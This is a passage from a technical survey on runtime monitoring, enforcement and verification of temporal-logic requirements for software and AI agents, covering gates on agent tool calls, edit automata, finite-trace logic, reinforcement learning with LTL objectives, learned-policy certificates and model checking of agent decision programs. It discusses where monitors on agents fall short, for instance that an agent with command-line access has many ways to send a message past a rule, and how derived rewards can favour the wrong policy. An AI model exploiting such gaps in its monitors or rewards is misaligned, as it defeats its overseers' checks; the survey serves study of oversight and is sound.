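Neither permanent verdict ever appears, however long the run, because a later repair can always reverse "currently violated" and a new failure can always reverse "currently satisfied". By contrast, ¬change U approved starts as currently violated, becomes permanently satisfied when an approval arrives, and becomes permanently violated if a change arrives first.

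"Currently violated" means that an obligation has not yet been met, though the agent may still be doing everything right. A program that blocked all the agent's actions on this verdict would also block the repair, so the gate that Xiao and colleagues describe blocks an action only when a violation would be permanent. A requirement like G(failure → F repaired) therefore never causes the gate to block an action.

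### Monitors for the μ-calculus with recursion

In *Adventures in Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) ask the same question about Hennessy–Milner logic with recursion, a variant of the modal μ-calculus in which □ and ◇ carry sets of actions. They interpret its formulas on infinite traces of actions. A monitor is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it accepts every trace that satisfies the formula and rejects every trace that violates it.

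A formula has a sound and complete monitor exactly when it is equivalent to a formula with no fixed points. The proof that every formula without fixed points has such a monitor builds the monitor piece by piece from the formula. "True" becomes "accept", "false" becomes "reject", and a conjunction becomes two monitors running side by side. For [A]φ, the monitor reads one action, continues with the monitor for φ if the action is in A, and accepts otherwise.

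If there are finitely many possible actions, any property that a monitor can decide on every trace can be written without fixed points. Suppose a monitor decides every trace, but there is no limit on how many actions it needs to see. Then there must be some first action after which there is still no limit, then some second action, and so on. These actions form an infinite trace that the monitor never decides, which contradicts the assumption. So there is a limit k, the property depends only on the first k actions, and a formula with only boxes and diamonds can list the acceptable sequences of k actions.

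Aceto and colleagues extend the result to any property of traces and any monitor, however sophisticated, whose verdicts are irrevocable and based on a finite prefix. This includes a language model that reads the log and gives final verdicts, provided those verdicts are always right.

Even G(refund → approved) has no complete monitor, because no finite prefix can confirm it. Aceto and colleagues therefore also study partial monitors, which are sound and catch either all violations or all satisfactions. The formula for continued safety, νX.(safe ∧ □X), has a monitor that catches all violations by unfolding the formula once per step and rejecting at the first unsafe state. The formula for reaching a goal, μX.(goal ∨ □X), has one that catches all satisfactions. The formula for "every failure is eventually repaired" puts a μ inside a ν and has neither kind of monitor. Aceto and colleagues define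 fragments of partially monitorable formulas by their syntax, so a tool can recognize these formulas without analysing any runs. They also prove that every property with a partial monitor has an equivalent formula in these fragments.

### What a mechanism that can only halt the agent enforces

If an action is irreversible, reporting a violation after it happens may be too late. Enforcement means intercepting each action before it takes effect. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that if a mechanism can only halt the system, it can enforce only safety properties.

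1. The mechanism sees one run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. This already excludes requirements that compare runs, such as the one about leaking a medical flag.
2. The mechanism can't see the future. If the run so far violates the policy, the mechanism must not allow it, even if a later step could put things right, because the system might stop before that step.
3. If the mechanism rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

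Together, these conditions amount to the definition of a safety property.

Schneider's example is a seller who must provide a service once the customer has paid. A halting mechanism can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller provide the service. Similarly, a gate on an agent's tool calls can block every call except the refund that a manager has just approved, but the agent can still never issue that refund.

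Safety properties can also be hard to enforce in practice. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the automaton recognizes every way of sending a message. An agent with command-line access has many ways to send one.

### What suppressing and inserting actions adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study edit automata, which are monitors that can halt a system, suppress an action it attempts, or insert one on its behalf. They require these monitors to be sound, so that the output always satisfies the policy, and transparent, so that runs that already comply are left unchanged.

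The monitor gains this extra power by reporting each action to the agent as successful while holding it back. It releases the held actions once they form an acceptable sequence. For example, if every change to customer data must eventually be audited, the monitor queues the changes and releases them when the agent calls the audit tool. A mechanism that can only halt the agent can't enforce this policy, because it would have to stop the agent at the first change, before any audit could happen.

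The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. In these, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. In the audit example, a prefix is valid if no change is waiting for an audit. One audit covers all the changes before it, so a compliant run has infinitely many valid prefixes.

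This fails if each item needs its own follow-up. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. If there are two or more resources, the program can always open another before closing the current one. It eventually closes each one, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release its queue. This problem doesn't arise with a single resource.

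The queue also needs memory. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that a finite automaton can recognize (the regular properties). Safety properties are again easier to enforce. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) reports an algorithm that takes a formula from a safety fragment of the μ-calculus with recursion and builds a monitor that enforces it by suppression.

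For agents, the assumption that a monitor can hold actions back is often false. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email if the program then waits for the reply. Most tool calls that fetch information raise the same problem, since the agent needs the real result to choose its next step. A monitor also can't suppress an outage. It can insert a call to the repair tool after a failure, but it can't make the call succeed, so it can't enforce "every failure is eventually repaired".

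Even when enforcement works, it may achieve less than the formula suggests. If the agent never calls the audit tool, its changes never take effect, and the output satisfies the policy because nothing has happened. A monitor that inserts the audit itself avoids this, if it can carry one out.

### Traces that end

Many agent sessions are short, so it seems natural to consider only finite runs, as LTL on finite traces (LTLf) does. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced LTLf in 2013. It has the same syntax as LTL, but "always" means at every point up to the last one, and "eventually" means at some point in that range. As *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) notes, every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton's current state determines which of the four verdicts applies. An accepting state means "satisfied"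 and any other state means "violated", and the verdict is permanent if every state reachable from there gives the same verdict.

Some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite runs. X p requires that a next step exists and that p holds there, so at the last step X p and X ¬p are both false, while on an infinite run exactly one of them is always true. Specifiers often need the weak next instead, which holds if p holds at the next step or if there is no next step. For example, G(delete → X logged) requires a log entry straight after every deletion. If the session ends on a deletion, the formula is false with the ordinary next and true with the weak one.

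The change is greater for recovery. On infinite runs, G F ok ("always eventually ok") is weaker than F G ok ("eventually always ok"). On a finite trace they are equivalent:

- G F ok applies to the last step as well, and there "eventually ok" can only mean "ok now". Conversely, if the last step is ok, then every earlier step has an ok step at or after it.
- If F G ok holds, then ok holds from some point to the end, which includes the last step. Conversely, if the last step is ok, then "always ok" holds from that step on.

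Both formulas reduce to "ok at the last step". Over 100 steps, an agent that works only on the last step therefore satisfies both, and one that fails only on the last step violates both.

This is unreasonable when the last step is arbitrary, and sessions often end simply because the agent has used up its token budget, a timer has run out or the user has closed the window. The verdict then depends on where the session was cut off. In the five-step run above, G(failure → F repaired) is true if the session ends after step 4 and false if it ends after step 3 or step 5, although the agent behaves identically up to the cut.

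Xiao and colleagues make the current verdict final when the session ends, so a trigger without its required response becomes a failure. This is reasonable if the agent decided to finish. If something else cut the session off, the verdict should remain "currently violated", and an evaluation should count such sessions separately. If the proposition "open" means that some failure is unrepaired, G(done → ¬open) forbids the agent from declaring its work done while a failure is open. This is a safety property, so a monitor can check it during the session, and cutting the session off can't make it false.

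Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions about the environment hold on the whole trace, a safety guarantee fails at the end of a session exactly when the monitor would already have found a permanent violation during the session. For other guarantees, a session can fail its evaluation even though no gate would have interrupted it.

The difference between G F ok and F G ok reappears when you consider all the finite prefixes of an infinite run. G F ok means that infinitely many of them end in an ok state, and F G ok means that all but finitely many do. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into an extension of LTLf for infinite runs, so that finite-trace techniques apply to infinite goals. Its proofs use formulas whose value on the growing prefix agrees, from some point on, with their value on the infinite run, though an observer can't tell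 whether the run has reached that point.

### Deadlines in place of liveness

The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "Every failure is repaired within 3 steps" is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{failure}\rightarrow(\mathit{repaired}\vee\mathbf{X}(\mathit{repaired}\vee\mathbf{X}(\mathit{repaired}\vee\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{repaired})))\big)$$

On infinite runs this is a safety property, like the promise to answer within ten steps. The monitor only has to count the steps since the oldest open failure. Suppose the five-step run of model A, which ended in D, continues with R, D, R. The failure at step 5 is still open at step 8, so the deadline formula is permanently violated, while G(failure → F repaired) is only currently violated.

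On finite traces, the deadline formula is a safety property only if it uses the weak next operator. With the ordinary next, a session that ends one step after a failure violates the formula even though the agent had two steps left to meet the deadline.

If an agent hangs after a failure, no further steps arrive and a step counter never reaches three, so a monitor needs a clock to detect the hang. Schneider observes that a mechanism that enforces by halting can enforce a maximum waiting time in execution steps, by stopping the system before the limit, but can't enforce one in seconds, because time passes even when the system is stopped. Stopping the system doesn't repair the failure either. But if the requirement also accepts a hand-over to a person, as in model B, a monitor that can insert the hand-over at the third step can guarantee by itself that the requirement is met.

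Some would go further and say that only deadlines matter in practice. G(failure → F repaired) allows a repair that comes ten years later, and no log could show a violation, so a customer could never hold a supplier to it. Every real session is finite and every user eventually stops waiting, so there is always a real deadline, even if nobody has written it down.

The deadline formula requires a number of steps. A designer who is still choosing a model's states often has no good source for that number, and a step in the model doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of time. Model B recovers from D within three steps. If you add a state in which the agent first diagnoses the fault, recovery takes up to four, and the deadline formula rejects the design even though nothing is wrong with it. Schneider notes that, in general, enforcing a stronger policy also enforces the weaker one but may forbid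 acceptable runs. The unbounded formula needs no number and still detects the fault in model A.

For a finite model without fairness assumptions, the two positions differ less than they appear to, because if every failure is eventually repaired, it is repaired within a number of steps no larger than the number of states. A longer path without a repair would visit some state twice, and repeating the loop between those visits would give a run with no repair at all. Checking the unbounded formula therefore shows whether any deadline would work, and if one would, the fixed-point iteration supplies it, as it did for model B. It makes sense to check liveness on the design first and then give the resulting bound to the monitor. If the deployed agent exceeds that bound, it has departed from the model.

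This link does not hold under a fairness assumption. Under strong fairness, model A always recovers, but no deadline holds on all its fair runs, so the deadline has to be chosen from measurements and from how many false alarms people will accept. For example, a deadline of six steps allows three repair attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds nine times out of ten, recovery will miss the deadline after about one failure in a thousand, even when the design is correct.

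## Theorems and experiments on learned policies

If each repair in model A succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of earlier attempts, then k repairs in a row fail with probability 0.1ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The run N, D, R, D, R, …, on which every repair fails, therefore has probability zero, and the system recovers from every failure with probability one. AG AF ok is still false in model A, because assigning probabilities does not exclude this run as a fairness assumption would.

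This conclusion holds for any fixed success probability s > 0, but s affects the waiting time. Each attempt takes two steps, so recovery from D takes 2/s steps on average, which is about 2.2 steps for s = 0.9 and 200 steps for s = 0.01.

The conclusion no longer holds if even a few failures are permanent. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of being permanent. The system then recovers from all of the first hundred failures with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If failures keep occurring, the probability that it recovers from all of them is zero.

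### Markov decision processes

Unlike Model A, a Markov decision process (MDP) gives the agent choices. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, the run depends only on chance, so every LTL formula has a definite probability of being true on it. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes this probability.

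*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool for learning and checking such policies, describes a gambler who starts with 5 units and wants 7. She wins each bet with probability 1/2, can stake up to three units depending on her wealth, and gives up the second time she is down to one unit. The best policy succeeds with probability 5/7. Because the bets are fair, her expected wealth stays at 5, so 7 times the probability of reaching 7 can't exceed 5. One policy that achieves 5/7 stakes two units when she has 5, three when she has 3 and one when she has 6, so she never gets down to one unit.

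If the MDP's transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find a policy that is most likely to satisfy a given LTL formula. As in model checking, it combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula into a product, then looks for end components. An end component is a part of the product where the agent can stay forever, visiting each of its states infinitely often. With probability one, a run eventually stays in an end component, so the algorithm only has to maximize the probability of reaching one where the agent can satisfy the formula.

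### From a formula to a reward

Reinforcement learning is used when the probabilities are unknown. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to increase the total. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ below 1, which keeps the total finite.

A designer who writes rewards by hand can easily reward the wrong thing. The alternative is to derive the rewards from a formula. A Büchi automaton for the formula runs alongside the environment, and the learner observes the states of both. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton takes accepting steps infinitely often, so it seems natural to give a reward of 1 for each accepting step.

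This can select the wrong policy. Suppose the formula is G F ok, every ok step earns 1, and the learner has two policies. Under the careful policy, the system is ok at every tenth step forever. Under the risky policy, there is a 0.5 probability that the system is ok at every step and a 0.5 probability that it is never ok. The careful policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But with γ = 0.99, the careful policy earns about 9.6 and the risky one earns 50 on average. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the risky policy earns on average five times as much per step in the long run. The learner prefers the risky policy because the reward depends on how often accepting steps occur, while the formula only requires that they occur infinitely often.

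Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) corrected this for learners that don't build a model of their environment, in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In their construction, each accepting step ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ. The learner receives a reward of 1 if the run ends this way and 0 otherwise. A run that would otherwise have infinitely many accepting steps ends this way with probability 1, however rare those steps are, so the careful policy earns 1 and the risky one earns 0.5.

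A run that eventually fails can still earn the reward from accepting steps it takes before failing. An agent that takes 20 accepting steps and then fails permanently earns the reward with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 88% for ζ = 0.9 but only 2% for ζ = 0.999. Hahn and colleagues prove that a policy's reward exceeds its true probability of satisfying the formula by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting steps before the run settles. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, any ζ gives the right answer in theory. Otherwise, ζ must be high enough to keep the error below the gap between the best and second-best policies, and that gap depends on the unknown probabilities.

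One of their experiments shows that a high ζ matters in practice even when theory allows any value. The learner chooses between two chains of states. One has accepting steps throughout but none after it ends, and the other has none until its end, where they continue forever. After 20,000 training episodes with a low ζ, the learner rated the chains equally good and chose at random, so it satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. When ζ was close enough to 1, the probability jumped to 1.

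Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had already proposed a translation in 2014, using Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of conditions and accepts a run that meets any one of them. The 2014 scheme rewarded the learner for one condition at a time, and Hahn and colleagues showed how this can fail. In their counterexample, four rooms form a square. The agent starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must settle in either of the other two rooms. Each move takes it at random to one of the two neighbouring rooms. Moving once and then staying put always works. But a reward for one condition covers only one of the two good rooms, so an agent that lands in the other one moves on and risks entering the forbidden room. If both directions are equally likely, the best policy for that reward succeeds with probability 2/3.

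Hahn and colleagues use Büchi automata that make at most one nondeterministic choice, or guess, and are deterministic afterwards. For F G ok, the learner chooses when to guess that the last outage is over. Random transitions don't depend on the guess, unlike the environment's moves in a synthesis game, so the learner can safely guess once it has reached a part of the system where it can avoid outages forever.

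The experiments tested the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states, including grid worlds and a traffic network. A model checker with full access to each model confirmed the probabilities the learner found. In 19 of the 21 models the best probability was 1, so the tests give more evidence about these easier cases, where theory allows any ζ.

The choice between automata for the same formula also affects the learned policy. In a test with *Mungojerrie*, Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for (F G x) ∨ (G F y) on a model with 108 decision points. After 2,000 episodes, the first reliably led to a policy that succeeded with probability 1, while the second usually led to one that succeeded with probability 0.5. They had expected the second to do worse because it lets the learner commit to "x forever" after a long stretch of x that later ends.

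### Why no finite amount of experience is enough

All of these translations leave open how much training the learner needs. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use the standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion. A formula is PAC-learnable if some learner, for any ε and δ, finds with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner isn't given them.

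"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when, for some fixed N, the first N steps of every run determine whether the formula is true. This excludes nearly every property in the earlier sections. F report isn't learnable, and neither is G(refund → approved), although a monitor can catch every violation of it. Even "every failure is repaired within 3 steps" is excluded, because the failure that breaks the rule can come arbitrarily late. "Every failure in the first 1,000 steps is repaired within 3 steps" is learnable.

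The proof uses two environments that differ only in a rare event. For example, an agent with a broken database might have two repair tools. At each attempt, one tool restores the database with probability p, the other destroys it with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The tools swap roles between the two environments, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An agent that always uses the right tool satisfies the formula F restored with probability one, and an agent that always uses the wrong tool never satisfies it.

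Until the agent has seen either tool do something, it has no evidence about which is which. After N attempts, it has seen nothing with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Whatever policy it then picks can be nearly optimal in only one of the two environments, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The error probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be no more than δ, the number of samples must satisfy

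$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

| Probability p of the rare event | Least number of samples for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

For any number of samples the learner takes, p can be small enough that they are insufficient. This holds even if the learner can try any action in any state at any time, as in a simulator. Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of environments for every other LTL formula that can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

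A fixed time limit removes the problem because a rare event then hardly matters. If the agent has only 100 steps and p is 0.0001, the right tool restores the database with probability about 0.01, so choosing the wrong tool lowers the probability of success by at most that much. Without a limit, the rare event is certain to happen eventually, so the same mistake lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

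The accompanying experiments ran existing learning algorithms, including the one by Hahn and colleagues, on this pair of environments and on a second one adapted from the work of Sadigh and colleagues. In the two-tool case, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether the learner has had enough samples.

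The theorem is about guarantees for all environments, so it doesn't mean that learning usually fails. The algorithms found good policies once they had enough samples. But rare events often matter most for an agent that handles outages or deletes data.

### Changing the objective or knowing more

One reply is to replace the LTL formula with an objective that depends less and less on later steps. An objective, which assigns a score to each infinite run, is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a learner can learn every such objective from a finite number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. If a program can also compute the score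 to any desired accuracy, the amount of computation is bounded too. Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

F restored fails this condition because a run that restores the database after a million steps scores 1 and a run that never restores it scores 0, yet the two can be identical for the first million steps. Discounted rewards meet the condition. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 917 steps change the total by at most 0.01. The paper proves that several discounted substitutes for LTL also meet the condition, but they agree with the original formula only in the limit as their discount factors approach 1.

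The guarantee is for the substitute, though, and a policy that is nearly optimal for the substitute can be far from optimal for the formula. Suppose the agent with two tools earns γᵏ for restoring the database after k steps, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001. The right tool then earns 0.0098 on average and the wrong one earns 0, so a learner guaranteed to get within 0.01 of the best score can still choose the tool that destroys the database. Choosing a γ closer to 1 fixes this case, but how close it has to be depends on p. It also increases the number of steps that count, to about 11,500 for γ = 0.999.

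The proof doesn't provide a practical method either. It treats every possible history of length H as a separate state, and the 2023 definition of learnability no longer requires the number of samples to be polynomial.

Other replies keep the formula and assume that the learner knows more about its environment. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues that gives a PAC guarantee if the user supplies a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. If the agent with two tools knows that p is at least 0.001, then 2,302 attempts give it at least a 0.9 probability of seeing one of the tools do something, and a single such event shows which tool is which. A physical process or a designed randomizer may justify such a bound, but it is hard to see where the number would come from for a payment service that somebody else runs.

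A 2014 algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu instead requires knowing how long the system takes to reach a steady state. For goals of the form "eventually p", a 2019 algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues works without this knowledge and returns its policy with a bound on how far the policy may be from the best. In the worst case the bound is 1, which gives no information, but the user can see when this happens.

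### Average reward

Under the substitutes, a useless policy could score higher than a good one because later rewards were discounted. One alternative is to maximize the average reward per step, which gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to translate a formula into rewards so that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The translation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so there is no parameter like ζ to choose.

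The rewards must depend on past steps as well as the current one. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. If rewards depend only on the current step, a car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same average reward as one that never goes, because a single trip doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that outputs rewards, can count visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one.

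For an arbitrary formula, the reward machine records which transitions have occurred so far. From this record it computes where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula, and it gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows one fixed way of doing so. The machine's size is exponential in the number of possible transitions, since 20 transitions allow more than a million records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a machine about the size of the formula's automaton is enough.

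The paper's algorithm learns a policy with the best average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k, requires accuracy 1/k and allows an error probability of 1/k². These error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one, only finitely many rounds fail and every policy the algorithm produces from some round on is optimal. This answers a question that Rajeev Alur and colleagues left open. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the algorithm never determines whether it has reached that round.

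Most earlier methods repeatedly reset the environment to its initial state during training, but a deployed agent that maintains a server has only one long run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025; journal version March 2026) presents a method that learns during such a run. Its policies converge to optimal ones if the environment is communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state. The paper also extends this result to environments with additional states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

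The method covers only absolute liveness properties, which are formulas φ equivalent to F φ. G F ok qualifies because "infinitely often from some point on" means the same as "infinitely often". The safety rule G(refund → approved) does not qualify, since one unapproved refund at the start makes it false for the whole run, even if every later refund is approved. Safety rules therefore need a separate mechanism, such as a shield. G(failure → F repaired) is a liveness property but not an absolute one. If a failure at the first step is never repaired and no others follow, the formula is true from the second step on but false for the whole run.

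The product of a communicating environment and an automaton may not be communicating, because the automaton may not be able to return to an earlier state. Kazemi and colleagues design their reward machine so that the product stays communicating. They report that on a range of communicating benchmarks, their method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the product wasn't communicating. When resets were allowed, its training times were competitive. Among the policies that satisfy the formula, the method can also choose one with the best average of some other quantity, such as cost.

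For many agents, the assumption about the environment is the main obstacle. In the database game from the section on algorithms, no action leads out of the state where the data is lost, and an agent can avoid that state forever by waiting, so the environment isn't communicating, even in the extended sense. Learning by trial and error during a single run would also be a bad idea there, because the agent couldn't recover from losing the data.

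### Certificates for trained policies

A learning algorithm doesn't need a guarantee if someone can verify the learned policy afterwards. A model checker can do this for a small finite model, as in the experiments by Hahn and colleagues. A robot controlled by a neural network has infinitely many possible states, so nobody can check them one by one. The usual approach is to look for a certificate, a function on the states whose properties imply that the policy meets its specification.

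For liveness without randomness, the certificate is a ranking function, a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the goal is reached, like the round numbers in model B. Random steps can undo progress, so the requirement becomes that the quantity falls on average. A non-negative function V is a ranking supermartingale if, in every state s outside the goal,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \le V(s) - \varepsilon$$

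where s′ is the random next state and ε is a fixed positive number. The goal is then reached with probability one, in at most V(s)/ε steps on average. Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced these functions for probabilistic programs in 2013.

In model A with repairs that succeed nine times out of ten, the values V(N) = 0, V(R) = 2 and V(D) = 3 satisfy the condition with ε = 1. From D, the next state is always R, so V falls from 3 to 2. From R, a failed repair raises V from 2 to 3, but the average next value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is below the limit of V(R) − ε = 1. This proves that recovery from D takes at most 3 steps on average, and the true average is about 2.2. Because the condition holds in every state that isn't ok, the system keeps returning to ok, so G F ok has probability one.

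A safety proof uses a non-negative function that never rises on average and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the function's initial value. The argument about the gambler has the same form. Her wealth divided by 7 never rises on average, equals 1 at her goal and starts at 5/7, so she reaches the goal with probability at most 5/7.

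For a neural policy, a second network can learn the certificate. Training makes the condition true on sampled states, and a separate check must show that it holds on all the others. In 2022, Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues did this for control systems with random disturbances by checking that the condition held with a safety margin at each point of a grid. If the network and the system can't change too quickly between neighbouring points, a large enough margin at each point guarantees the condition at the states around it. The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four.

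A certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model. If engineers estimated them from logs that don't include the event that destroys the database, the certificate will be wrong about the agent even though it is valid for the model. This is the two-tool problem again, except that here it is the engineers who have seen too little data.

### Checking networks with memory against full LTL

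One way to avoid estimating probabilities is to list the possible next states without assigning likelihoods to them. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) does this for several neural agents acting in one environment. Each agent sees only part of the environment and may have memory, as in a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next. With this approach, a proof covers every possible run, however unlikely.

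The method requires piecewise-linear systems, which can be described with linear inequalities and a finite number of either-or choices. These include networks built from the common ReLU unit. Each unit contributes one choice, because it outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Other systems have to be approximated first.

A formula is bounded if it concerns only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method checks a bounded formula by writing out all the steps as a single set of constraints and using a solver to search for a violation, so bounded formulas are decidable. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps. If one step involves 50 either-or choices, 20 steps involve at most 1,050. The solving time, however, can grow exponentially with the number of choices.

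Hosseini and colleagues use two algorithms for these constraints. The faster one computes lower and upper bounds for each variable and carries them forward from step to step. It can prove a formula but can't refute one, because the bounds may include states that the system never reaches. For instance, if x and y are always equal and both lie between 0 and 1, the bounds alone still allow x = 1 and y = 0. The slower algorithm solves the constraints exactly, using the bounds to settle some of the either-or choices in advance.

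The printed pseudocode for the faster algorithm can miss violations of the final condition because it tests the condition only where all variables are at their lowest and where all are at their highest. For example, x − y ≤ 0 passes both tests on the unit square but fails at x = 1 and y = 0. A correct test uses whichever corner is worst for the condition.

Checking formulas with "always", "eventually" or "until" is undecidable in general for these systems, so Hosseini and colleagues use three partial methods: following paths for a limited number of steps, searching for paths that return to an earlier state, and searching for invariants that prove safety. A path that returns to an earlier state can repeat forever, so a finite search can find an infinite run that violates a liveness property.

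In a system with real-valued states, a run may never return to an earlier state. If x starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches 0 or repeats a value. The property "x eventually reaches 0" is therefore false, but a search for a repeating path will never find the counterexample. This can't happen in finite models, where some counterexample always ends in a loop.

The tests used simulated environments from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, standard libraries for single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning, respectively. On bounded formulas, the method was faster than the best earlier method in every case, by up to a factor of ten. Hosseini and colleagues also verified unbounded formulas, which they describe as a first for agents of this kind.

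## Case studies that model-check agent designs

Hosseini and colleagues could check neural agents because linear inequalities described the agents' entire environment. Nobody has such a description of real airspace or a customer's inbox. Researchers who model-check agents for those settings usually check only the decision-making program, or the program that determines what effects a language model's output can have.

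### Checking decisions instead of their effects

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) reviews work on robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft that have a separate decision-making program. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, an autopilot flies to the chosen destination, and the decision-making program intervenes only to change the destination or deal with a fault. Engineers analyse the autopilot mathematically and test it in simulation, test the hardware in the real world, and model-check only the decision-making program. Model checking is feasible because this program mostly uses on-or-off alerts that a value has crossed a threshold, rather than exact sensor readings.

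The decision-making program is a "rational agent", one with explicit reasons for its choices. Its programmer writes its initial beliefs and its plans for reacting to events. The requirements are LTL formulas with extra operators, including B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". The AJPF tool runs the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine and explores every execution, so nobody has to build a separate model by hand. Wherever information could arrive from outside, AJPF tries every combination of inputs, which means 1,024 combinations each time for just ten on-or-off alerts.

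One of the examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(B\,\mathit{can\_leave}\rightarrow(B\,\mathit{found}\vee B\,\mathit{area\_empty})\big)$$

Whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. This holds for every pattern of sensor inputs, but the robot may still leave someone buried under rubble. Proving that it finds the person or that the area really is empty also requires assuming that its sensors detect people accurately and its motors work. Other methods have to justify those assumptions.

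Fisher and colleagues defend this restriction on the ground that nobody can have an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove that an action will have its intended effect. One can prove that the agent never knowingly chooses a harmful course:

$$B(\varphi\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{bad})\rightarrow\neg I\varphi$$

The formula requires that an agent not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad. The article compares this with aircraft certification, which usually assumes that a human pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. With a program, one can check the intention instead of assuming it. The weakness is that an agent with no beliefs about consequences satisfies the formula automatically. The article leaves the accuracy of the agent's beliefs to other analysis.

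In the satellite example, the satellite should keep to a path, but a broken fuel line can vent and push it off, so "the satellite always believes it is on its path" cannot be proved. AJPF could verify that whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually forms an intention to return. To prove that it does return, and eventually stays on the path, the researchers had to assume that the control systems for reaching and keeping the path work.

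Failed attempts to prove this kind of property exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move somewhere else arrived while the satellite was dealing with a fault, and the program tried to send the satellite to two positions at once. When the researchers also allowed for thruster faults that nothing can fix, they could still prove

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\mathbf{G}\,B\,\mathit{on\_path}\vee B\,\mathit{informed}\big)$$

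so that eventually the agent either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem. This is close to model B's guarantee that the agent recovers or hands over.

For the unmanned aircraft, Fisher and colleagues translated three of the British "Rules of the Air" into formulas. Two of them are:

- If the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right.
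- If the agent believes that it is changing heading as part of navigation near an aerodrome, and doesn't believe that anyone has told it otherwise, it doesn't believe that its direction is to the right.

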